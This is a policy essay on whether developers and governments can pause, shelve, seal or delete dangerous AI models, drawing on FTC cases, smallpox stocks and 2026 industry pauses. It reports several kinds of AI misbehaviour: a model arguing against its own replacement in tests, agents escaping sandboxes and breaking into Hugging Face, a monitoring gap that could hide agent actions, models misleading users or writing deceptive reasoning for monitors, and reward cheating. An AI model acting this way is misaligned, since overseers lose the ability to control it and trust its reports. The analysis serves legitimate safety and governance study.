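In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also interviews each model about its development and use before retiring it, and records any preferences the model expresses, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement and asked for more support for users attached to particular models. According to Anthropic's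 *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Claude Opus 3, which the company retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process.

The promise contains no exception for dangerous models. For almost four months, it conflicted with a clause in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that required the company to delete a released model it could not protect from theft. Anthropic then dropped the clause. Haggstrom thinks a sudden discovery of extreme danger is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have promised preservation at all. An exception for such a case would have met his objection without weakening the rest of the promise much. The promise also does not cover what happens if Anthropic fails, when creditors might want to sell the weights.

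Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights as more than he had seen from any other developer, but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. Users of GPT-4o wanted that too. Their protests succeeded quickly because OpenAI still had the weights and could turn the model back on. If it had deleted them, it could have offered only apologies or an imitation. Haggstrom thought the users' attachment was misguided because GPT-4o's flattery risked reinforcing their prejudices, but he accepted that the episode showed a commercial reason to keep old models. If the model was harming people, the episode also supports deletion, because keeping the weights allowed customers to overturn the decision to withdraw it. The final retirement was a much easier test of OpenAI's resolve because few people still used the model.

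### Possible claims of the model itself

Anthropic's most speculative reason for keeping retired models is that they might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, especially by a model with different values, and sometimes resorted to harmful behaviour when the scenario left no milder option. Anthropic hopes models will behave better if retirement is less final. Haggstrom rejects this reason, arguing that a developer that has to placate a model should not have built it. He takes the moral reason more seriously and thinks uncertainty about whether AI can be sentient justifies some caution.

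Storing a dangerous model may not help it much. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* calls Anthropic's promise to preserve weights a good precedent but finds the case for a direct benefit weaker than it first seems. Stored weights compute nothing, so if a model has experiences, it presumably has none while nobody runs it. Preservation allows people to run it later, perhaps when they better understand whether models have experiences. Sealed storage allows this as well as an ordinary data centre does, so the moral argument for preservation gives no reason to leave a dangerous model where people can easily reach it. Decision-makers also have to weigh this argument against the interests of the people the model could harm, whose capacity to suffer is not in doubt.

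### Orders to destroy models

Since 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has required some companies to destroy models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024) explains that the aim is usually to stop a company from profiting from data it obtained illegally, which it might still do if it deleted the data but kept a model trained on them.

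The FTC first used this remedy against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that had deceptively collected Facebook users' data. The FTC (2019) reported that the company was by then bankrupt and never answered the charges. The FTC's *Final Order* of 25 November 2019 gave the company ten days from its effective date to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them, and 30 days to confirm the deletion in a statement under penalty of perjury. The company could keep material for as long as a government agency asked it to. It is unclear who at the defunct company could have carried out the order.

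The Everalbum case of 2021 is better documented. According to the FTC, the company turned on face recognition for most users of its photo app without asking them, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to destroy, within 90 days, any model it had developed even partly from users' faces. The World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* describes how comments led the FTC to open the report, which let outsiders see how the company had responded. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, wrote that it had sent the FTC statements confirming the deletion, and that it had not used data from the app to train the technology it was selling.

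This report shows only that the company told the FTC it had destroyed the algorithms, although Mintz treats it as proof that FTC orders lead to their destruction. A false statement to the FTC would have been a crime. The order also allowed the FTC to demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer. These powers could expose a company that kept selling a forbidden model, but would probably not reveal a copy that an employee had taken home on a portable drive.

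Some later orders covered models that may never have existed. The FTC's 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a children's diet app from the company formerly known as Weight Watchers, required the company to delete any models derived from children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody had accused Kurbo of training such a model. CyberScoop reported that in 2023 the FTC also required Ring, Amazon's camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed.

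The closest precedent for destroying a model because it is dangerous is the case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, in December 2023. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and false matches led staff to follow innocent customers, ban them from shops or report them to the police. The FTC's proposed settlement required the company to delete customers' images and any models derived from them. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a law article, distinguishes deleting a model because of how a company uses it from deleting it because of where its data came from. Only the first reason could apply to a frontier model whose developer had obtained its data lawfully. Even then, Rite Aid's system had already harmed identifiable people, whereas a regulator would want to act against a model that could help cause an epidemic before it hurt anyone.

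The FTC has become less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people saw such remedies as "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule them out (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million users' photos to the face-recognition company Clarifai in 2014 without telling the users. The settlement required no deletion, and the FTC had not accused Clarifai of any wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Clarifai then told the office of Lori Trahan, the congresswoman behind the FRONTIER Act, that it had also deleted the models trained on them. It did not say how long it had used those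 models, and nobody outside the company knows whether versions survive through licences or in other models built from them.

### Copyright holders who want models destroyed

Copyright law offers another route to a deletion order. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training ChatGPT on its articles, it asked the court for "destruction" as well as money. Local News Matters explained that this would cover OpenAI's trained models, such as GPT-4, and the training data needed to rebuild them. An American court can order the destruction of infringing copies in its final judgment. The Times would first have to win, and then persuade the judge that the models themselves count as infringing copies or that only destruction would be an adequate remedy.

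No court had done this in the Times case by November 2026. Both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein on 4 September to decide central questions without a jury. According to PPC Land, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. The main question is whether training was "fair use", which does not require permission. OpenAI argues that its models turn the articles into something new. The publishers answer that chatbots replace their journalism, and quote OpenAI's head of ChatGPT as calling its products "largely substitutive", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November.

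The federal government supports OpenAI in the New York Times' copyright case. In its September filing, the US Department of Justice (2026) cited the president's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the department also argued that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm". The filing concerns fair use, but a judge who accepted that reasoning would be unlikely to order the destruction of a leading model. Even if the publishers won completely, OpenAI might only have to pay them. Anthropic settled with book authors for $1.5 billion, the Free Speech Center notes, and kept selling its models.

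A delay this long also limits what destruction could achieve. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a destruction order would have to cover its successors to matter commercially, and the publishers would have to show how each successor depended on the disputed articles. Meanwhile, the publishers need OpenAI to preserve its models and records as evidence, even though they want it to destroy some of them later.

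### What outlasts a deleted system

Even complete deletion does not undo the effects an AI system had while in use. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) sorts these lasting effects into six kinds: lost public trust, responsibility that nobody accepts, skills that staff have lost, false entries in records, working routines built around the system, and harm that has not been remedied. An organisation may restore its old routines but find that nobody remembers how to do the work well, or it may retrain its staff but leave the system's judgments in its files.

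Frimpong's best evidence comes from the Netherlands. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Youth services took more than 1,600 children from affected homes. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but government reports that year showed fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Most of this harm began while the algorithm was in service, so withdrawing it mainly left existing harm unremedied rather than creating a separate danger.

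His other example, a hiring tool that Amazon developed between 2014 and 2017, provides much less support. The tool marked down applications that contained the word "women's", and Amazon abandoned it. Frimpong suggests that recruiters may have kept judging applications in some of the same ways, but acknowledges that no public evidence shows they did.

Neither case involved a frontier model, but deleting one would have some of the same effects. Software that the model wrote would stay in use, along with any flaws, and other developers might have trained their own models on its answers. A company that had let the model do most of its programming might no longer employ people who understood the code. Deleting the model would also make some of these problems harder to trace, unless the developer kept a record of what the model had done and for whom.

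Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system. An organisation would archive the system's outputs and decisions, review failures, check its data, give affected people a way to appeal and name an officer responsible for the remaining risks. He admits that few organisations would do this voluntarily, because they would be collecting evidence against themselves. He expects the checklist to work only if regulators or large customers insist on it and the law protects honest reports, as it does in aviation. A developer could follow most of the checklist and still delete the weights, since the records and the weights are separate files.

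### The smallpox stocks

Governments have faced a similar choice over the smallpox virus for more than 30 years. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or gave them up, and the only declared stocks are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia.

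In 1990 a WHO committee recommended that the two laboratories holding smallpox virus destroy their stocks by the end of 1993. The deadline was later moved to June 1995, then June 1999, then the end of 2002. In 2002 the World Health Assembly allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research and set no new deadline. It reconsidered the question in 2007, 2011 and 2014, and the laboratories kept their stocks each time.

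Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox virus fear that it could escape into a population that is no longer routinely vaccinated. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. They also argue that scientists have sequenced the virus's genome and rarely need live samples. Supporters of keeping the virus answer that a state or terrorist group may have secret stocks, and that researchers need live virus to test drugs and vaccines. Research with the live virus helped produce tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that the United States approved in 2018.

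Two discoveries weakened confidence that anyone could eliminate the smallpox virus completely. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of it from the 1950s in a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, and some of the virus was still alive. In 2017 it emerged that Canadian researchers had rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA they had ordered by post. Someone with enough skill could presumably do the same with smallpox. Proponents of keeping the virus argue that destroying it would therefore achieve little, while their opponents reply that being able to rebuild it also makes the stored samples less necessary.

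AI weights are easier to copy than a virus is to grow, so a developer can be even less sure that it has found every copy. Unlike a virus, though, a lost model needs computers to run it before it can spread, and rebuilding one costs far more than ordering DNA. WHO inspects the two smallpox laboratories, but there is no comparable international inspection of developers that store dangerous weights. The most useful lesson from smallpox concerns deadlines, because the stocks remain for as long as governments disagree about destroying them.

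### Sealed storage and other compromises

As a compromise, a reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested moving the weights of a dangerous model to a high-security site with no network connection, letting safety researchers study them there for a time, and setting a date for permanent deletion. A developer could make this more secure by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among several parties, so that no single party could decrypt them.

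In 1979 the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key among several parties. Suppose there are five, which might be the developer, a regulator, a university and two foreign institutes, and any three should be able to recover the key. The key is a number, s. A computer chooses two more numbers, a and b, at random, and gives each party one point on the curve f(x) = s + ax + bx² as its share. Any three points determine the curve, so three parties can recover s, which is the curve's value at x = 0. Two parties who pool their shares learn nothing about the key, because for every possible s there is a curve that passes through both their points. In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.

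This method also makes deletion easier. If three of the five parties destroy their shares, nobody can recover the key, and every encrypted copy becomes useless at once, including backups the developer has forgotten. But the method protects only the encrypted copies. The other parties cannot rule out that the developer kept an unencrypted copy or the original key. Researchers also need a working copy whenever they study the model, and someone could steal it. If most of the parties are in one country, its government could order them to open the file. If any three parties lose their shares by accident, the model is gone.

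The deletion date could slip as the smallpox deadlines did, because researchers can nearly always name one more useful experiment. The parties could instead agree to destroy their shares on a fixed date unless four of the five voted to renew the arrangement, which would make deletion the default. Any three parties could still break the agreement by keeping their shares and opening the file together, so this rule also depends on trust, though in several institutions instead of one company.

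A developer can also delete the weights and keep the test results, conversation records, training data and code. This preserves much of the evidence and removes the file most worth stealing, but the company could still build the model again. Alternatively, the developer can give its only copy of the model to a government institute. The institute might study the model more impartially because it has no product to sell, but it would belong to the same government as the intelligence agencies and armed forces that might want to use the model.

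## Whether a developer can stop a valuable model under commercial pressure

A developer has to stop using a dangerous model before anyone can seal it in storage or delete it. Stopping costs money, and a simple calculation shows why a self-interested company may keep using the model for too long, even if it knows exactly how dangerous the model is.

### When stopping pays

A company that continues with a model gains V if nothing goes wrong and loses L in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is p, continuing is worth (1 − p)V − pL to the company on average, while stopping is worth zero. The company therefore does better to stop when p is greater than V/(V + L). The same calculation applies to society, with larger quantities. If B is the benefit to everyone, including the company, and H is the harm to everyone, society does better to stop when p is greater than B/(B + H).

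Some invented figures show how far apart the two thresholds can be. Suppose a company would gain $20 billion from a new model, and a disaster would wipe out the company's $500 billion value. Its threshold is 20/520, or about 3.8 per cent. If society as a whole would gain $60 billion from the model but lose $10 trillion in a disaster, society's threshold is 60/10,060, or about 0.6 per cent. At any risk between 0.6 and 3.8 per cent, the company would continue when society would stop. At 2 per cent, the company would gain $9.6 billion on average by continuing, while society would lose $141 billion.

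The company is too willing to continue because it receives a third of the benefit but suffers only a twentieth of the harm. A developer with a small share of the benefit and a large share of the harm would stop too readily. Suppose another model repairs software so well that society would gain $60 billion, but its worst failure would cost society $100 billion. Society should accept a risk of that failure of up to 37.5 per cent. But the developer earns only $5 billion, because most of the benefit goes to people who use the repaired software without paying for the model. If it were blamed for a failure, it would lose $50 billion in lawsuits and lost business, so it stops at a risk of about 9 per cent. Blame is often lopsided because the victims of a faulty model can name its maker, while people whose computers were broken into because a useful model was withheld will probably never know that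 was the reason.

In a 1986 article, the economist Steven Shavell called firms that cannot pay for all the harm they cause "judgment proof" and showed that they take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too often. In the first example, the company loses $500 billion whether the disaster costs the world $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The problem is worse when a company has less to lose. A developer with only $5 billion left would continue for a gain of $20 billion unless the risk exceeded 80 per cent.

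Nobody can measure p for a kind of disaster that has never happened, and managers who want to release a model may persuade themselves that p is low. But the calculation leaves out how much managers value their own lives and reputations, so they may stop earlier than they would if they considered only the company's finances.

A pause is much easier to justify than giving up a model altogether. Suppose a pause costs the developer D and lowers the chance of disaster by r, and a disaster would cost the developer L. The pause is worthwhile if rL is greater than D. If a pause costs $2 billion and a disaster would cost $500 billion, the pause only has to lower the risk by more than 0.4 percentage points. A company that would never abandon a profitable model may therefore still pause work on it, perhaps several times.

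### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had the legal power to do this and owed investors no duty to make money. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the offer unless the directors resigned and Altman returned.

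Many employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

A law firm reviewed the events, and OpenAI's summary of its findings, published in March 2024, attributed the chief executive's dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The dispute was not about a model, and the directors gave staff very little explanation. Employees who would not accept losing a popular chief executive with so little explanation might have accepted losing a model if the board had shown them alarming test results.

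The crisis does show that a board's legal power is of little use if most of the staff refuse to cooperate and a rich company is ready to hire them. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there. A board that tried to shut down a valuable model would have to deal with the same employees and the same investor.

### The pauses and the shelved model of 2026

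OpenAI and Anthropic halted, delayed or held back work on their models at least six times in the second half of 2026. Neither company is known to have published what any of these decisions cost.

| When | Developer | What it stopped | For how long | Over by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Yes |
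| Summer, disclosed 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks | Probably |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improved | Unclear |
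| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No |

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI admitted the break-in on 21 July, about a week after Hugging Face detected it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

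On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for models it meant to release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources to safety. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives some evidence that the company had learned from the break-in. It describes a new test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task, which may lead it to go beyond its permitted target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public service, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI designed and ran the test, and the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the pause.

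Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. The company stopped reinforcement learning on riskier tasks and halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

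Outside evaluators working inside AI companies could in principle check whether a pause was real. Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit such evaluators are excellent, but reports that neither company gives them full employee access, partly to protect its trade secrets.

OpenAI's September pause was broader than the one in August because it also covered the company's internal use of its models. It began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, some leading to the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports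 that the company resumed training and internal use on 1 October.

The company disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another outside evaluator, had published the results of an earlier review the day before. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when it was safe to restart, and the public had to rely on its assurances.

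### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor, gave up less easily and was better at handling complex jobs on its own. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes carried on without asking them, even when using outside tools could be risky. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained these faults to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters report, adds that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor.

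OpenAI went further than a pause by giving up a finished product a few weeks before its planned release. The loss was modest, though, because customers still had a recent model in GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than four weeks. OpenAI also had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold back the unreleased model, because a model that lies about its work is a worse product.

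OpenAI also kept the base model, the most expensive part of the model, and hoped to build later GPT-6 models from it. A base model is the product of pretraining, before the further training that shapes how a model behaves. Reusing it makes sense if the faults arose in the later training, but OpenAI was still looking for their cause when it announced the decision.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026). It is unclear whether the new model uses the old base. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model "Critical" for cyberattacks and "High" for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI thus held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved,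 but released a model with more dangerous abilities once it considered the safeguards good enough.

### Anthropic's delays in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed three separate delays. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough, and had limited internal use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on all three but treats them as one delay, as if the six weeks applied to a release.

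The pretraining delay was still in force on 3 December (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said he might extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He gave no end date for the pause in general releases. The scope of that pause is also uncertain, since Anthropic had updated both its Mythos and Fable models in recent months, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

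Besides delaying the model, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models. The staff transfers may set Anthropic back more than the six-week delay, because people who used to make its models more capable will be doing other work indefinitely.

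At the same time, Anthropic began a trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop the next one. The law Amodei proposes would make every American developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. That is roughly what one would expect from a company that takes the danger seriously but fears falling behind.

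Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pauses, both of which followed an escape. By September, OpenAI had good reason to fear the consequences of another escape. Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. In the calculation above, these events had raised L, so a company that cared only about its own interests might also have paused. The motive makes little difference to the public after a visible incident, but it matters much more when a model has a dangerous ability that has not yet caused one.

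### Employees who want to stop

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely to the public. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

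The employees worried more about controlling the models than about their misuse. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning them by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote before acting. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

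Mills relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies, and named none of them. Their anonymity is understandable, since employees who speak out could lose their jobs and valuable shares, but it prevents readers from knowing how many of the sources worked on the models or whether their views were typical. Two dozen sources is also a small number for companies of this size, though it is large for a news report. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* and articles in other outlets repeated the story, but they are based on Axios's report and do not confirm it independently.

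Some public statements support this. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Many Anthropic employees, including some senior leaders, had signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of development. But they wanted the industry to slow down together, which is a much milder demand than asking their own employer to stop.

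Neither company denied the report. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills about new safety rules, which might delay future models. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a model is not safe just because outsiders cannot use it, and that the company might choose to go more slowly at its own expense. The spokesperson also mentioned a delay to pretraining, probably the one Amodei announced the following week. If so, Anthropic had decided on it before the article appeared.

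Neither reply addressed the employees' fear that executives would put profit before safety. The companies were also considering a compromise that would do little to ease that fear. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* explains that they could keep their best models internal and sell products that use some of the models' abilities in business, science or mathematics. A company could then earn money from a model it considered too dangerous to release, and would have less reason to give it up.

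In 2023 OpenAI's employees won because almost all of them threatened to leave at once, and because they wanted the company to carry on much as before. Employees who want to halt training are in a weaker position. They appear to be a minority, a halt would reduce the value of their own shares, and a competitor might hire them to do the work they objected to. They may still have some influence if they include the few specialists without whom a training run would fail. They can also inform outsiders. In response to the Axios report, Democratic congressman Greg Casar called for the public to hear from them directly.

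### Shareholders and competitors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in a listing that raised $81 billion, the most in history. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day but fell to around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month. The shares first fell below their issue price on 24 November, the day of the Axios report. Six days later, Anthropic announced that its next model would be late, although a company in this position might be expected to avoid bad news.

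*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. At a value of $1.3 trillion, that is a gain of roughly $90 billion. Investors may have concluded that a short delay would cost little and lower the risk of a disaster or of harsher regulation. But rumours over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI might also have attracted buyers, although the company did not confirm them and some experts doubted them. One morning's trading is also weak evidence of how shareholders would react if Anthropic abandoned a model or stopped for a year.

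The listing makes it easier for Anthropic to stop a model in some ways and harder in others. With $81 billion in new money, it can afford to wait without relying on next month's revenue to pay for its computers. It also has more to lose. If a disaster would destroy $1.3 trillion of value and a model would bring in $20 billion, the company should stop at a risk of about 1.5 per cent, instead of the 3.8 per cent in the earlier example. That is closer to society's threshold but still more than twice as high. But shareholders who bought at a high price expect the company to grow quickly, and can sell if it does not.

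Large investment funds have a further reason for caution because they own shares in nearly every listed company. A disaster that damaged the whole economy would cost them far more than their stake in Anthropic, so in theory they should want the company to stop a dangerous model sooner than a shareholder who owned only Anthropic stock would. But fund managers may not press a company to give up revenue for this reason, because their clients tend to judge them by short-term results.

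Competition makes even a short delay commercially damaging. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could erase up to half its lead. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. In OpenAI's own comparison, the new model outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work, at about a twentieth of the cost.

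Several careful developers can also fail to stop a dangerous model where one would have succeeded. Suppose five companies could each release the same dangerous model, and each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising the danger and stopping. If they judge independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The most optimistic company determines whether the model is released. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). It arises even if every company wants only what is best for society, so better incentives would not remove it. The companies would have to share their evidence or accept a common decision.

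Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei explains neither why he thinks safe AI is possible nor why he would notice if he were wrong. This is a serious weakness because the promise depends on one person's estimate of the risk, and he has built a company worth over a trillion dollars on the belief that the risk is manageable. Even if he is sincere, he may need much stronger evidence to change his mind than an outsider would.

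Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every developer in the world took part. Amodei's answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of competitors. If he would accept a universal pause, the obstacle is getting developers to coordinate, but if he would reject it because of the benefits of AI, an agreement among developers would not lead Anthropic to stop.

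### A fictional vote and some exercises

In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, a fictional American company called OpenBrain relies on its best model, Agent-4, for most of its research. Staff find signs that the model is deceiving them, but no proof. A Chinese competitor is about two months behind. After someone leaks the story to the press, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

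In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee votes narrowly to continue with some quick repairs, and AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, it votes to slow down. The staff then confirm that Agent-4 is working against them, shut it down and return to older models that they can monitor. The story illustrates how close such a decision could be. The committee has the same facts in both endings, and the result would change if one or two members estimated the risk, or the value of a two-month lead, differently. Both outcomes are fictional, so they are not evidence that a vote to continue would be fatal or that a slowdown would work.

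The same team ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing the scenario. Participants play company heads, governments and sometimes AI systems, and decide what to do as events unfold. Another exercise, Intelligence Rising, has a longer published record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 Intelligence Rising games over four years. It found that races between players were destabilising, that company and national interests were hard to reconcile, and that players needed international cooperation to limit the risk of catastrophe.

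Role-playing exercises can reveal a move nobody had planned for, such as a government taking over a company that tries to stop. They are a poor guide to how often real managers would stop a model, because the organisers' rules largely determine how dangerous it is to continue, and the players lose no money, shares or job whatever they choose. A developer could learn more by rehearsing with the managers who would make the decision. They would receive ambiguous test results for a model due for release the following week, along with the company's real sales forecasts, and have a day to decide. An outside observer could record how long they took, who overruled whom and what evidence would have changed the decision.

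## Whether governments use the power to stop a model well

On 12 June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models out of service. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government lifted the controls 18 days later. How well it used its power depends on whether it had good evidence, acted at the right speed, gave notice and reasons, treated rival companies equally and left a way to appeal.

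### From launch to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong filters against helping with cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners for defensive work. American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

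Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to make Fable 5 do what its safeguards should prevent. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the flaw to White House officials on Thursday, during a call about something else. They suggested he speak to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks.

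Senior officials met on Friday morning. At 1 p.m., according to Anthropic's side, the government called and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Amodei argued with officials over three calls and did not promise to withdraw the model. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access. On this account, the deadline passed almost three hours before Anthropic had a written order. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the letter instead, but Axios places the deadline earlier, as do Herrera and Nolan.

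### What the order required

Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, unless they were permanent residents. American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

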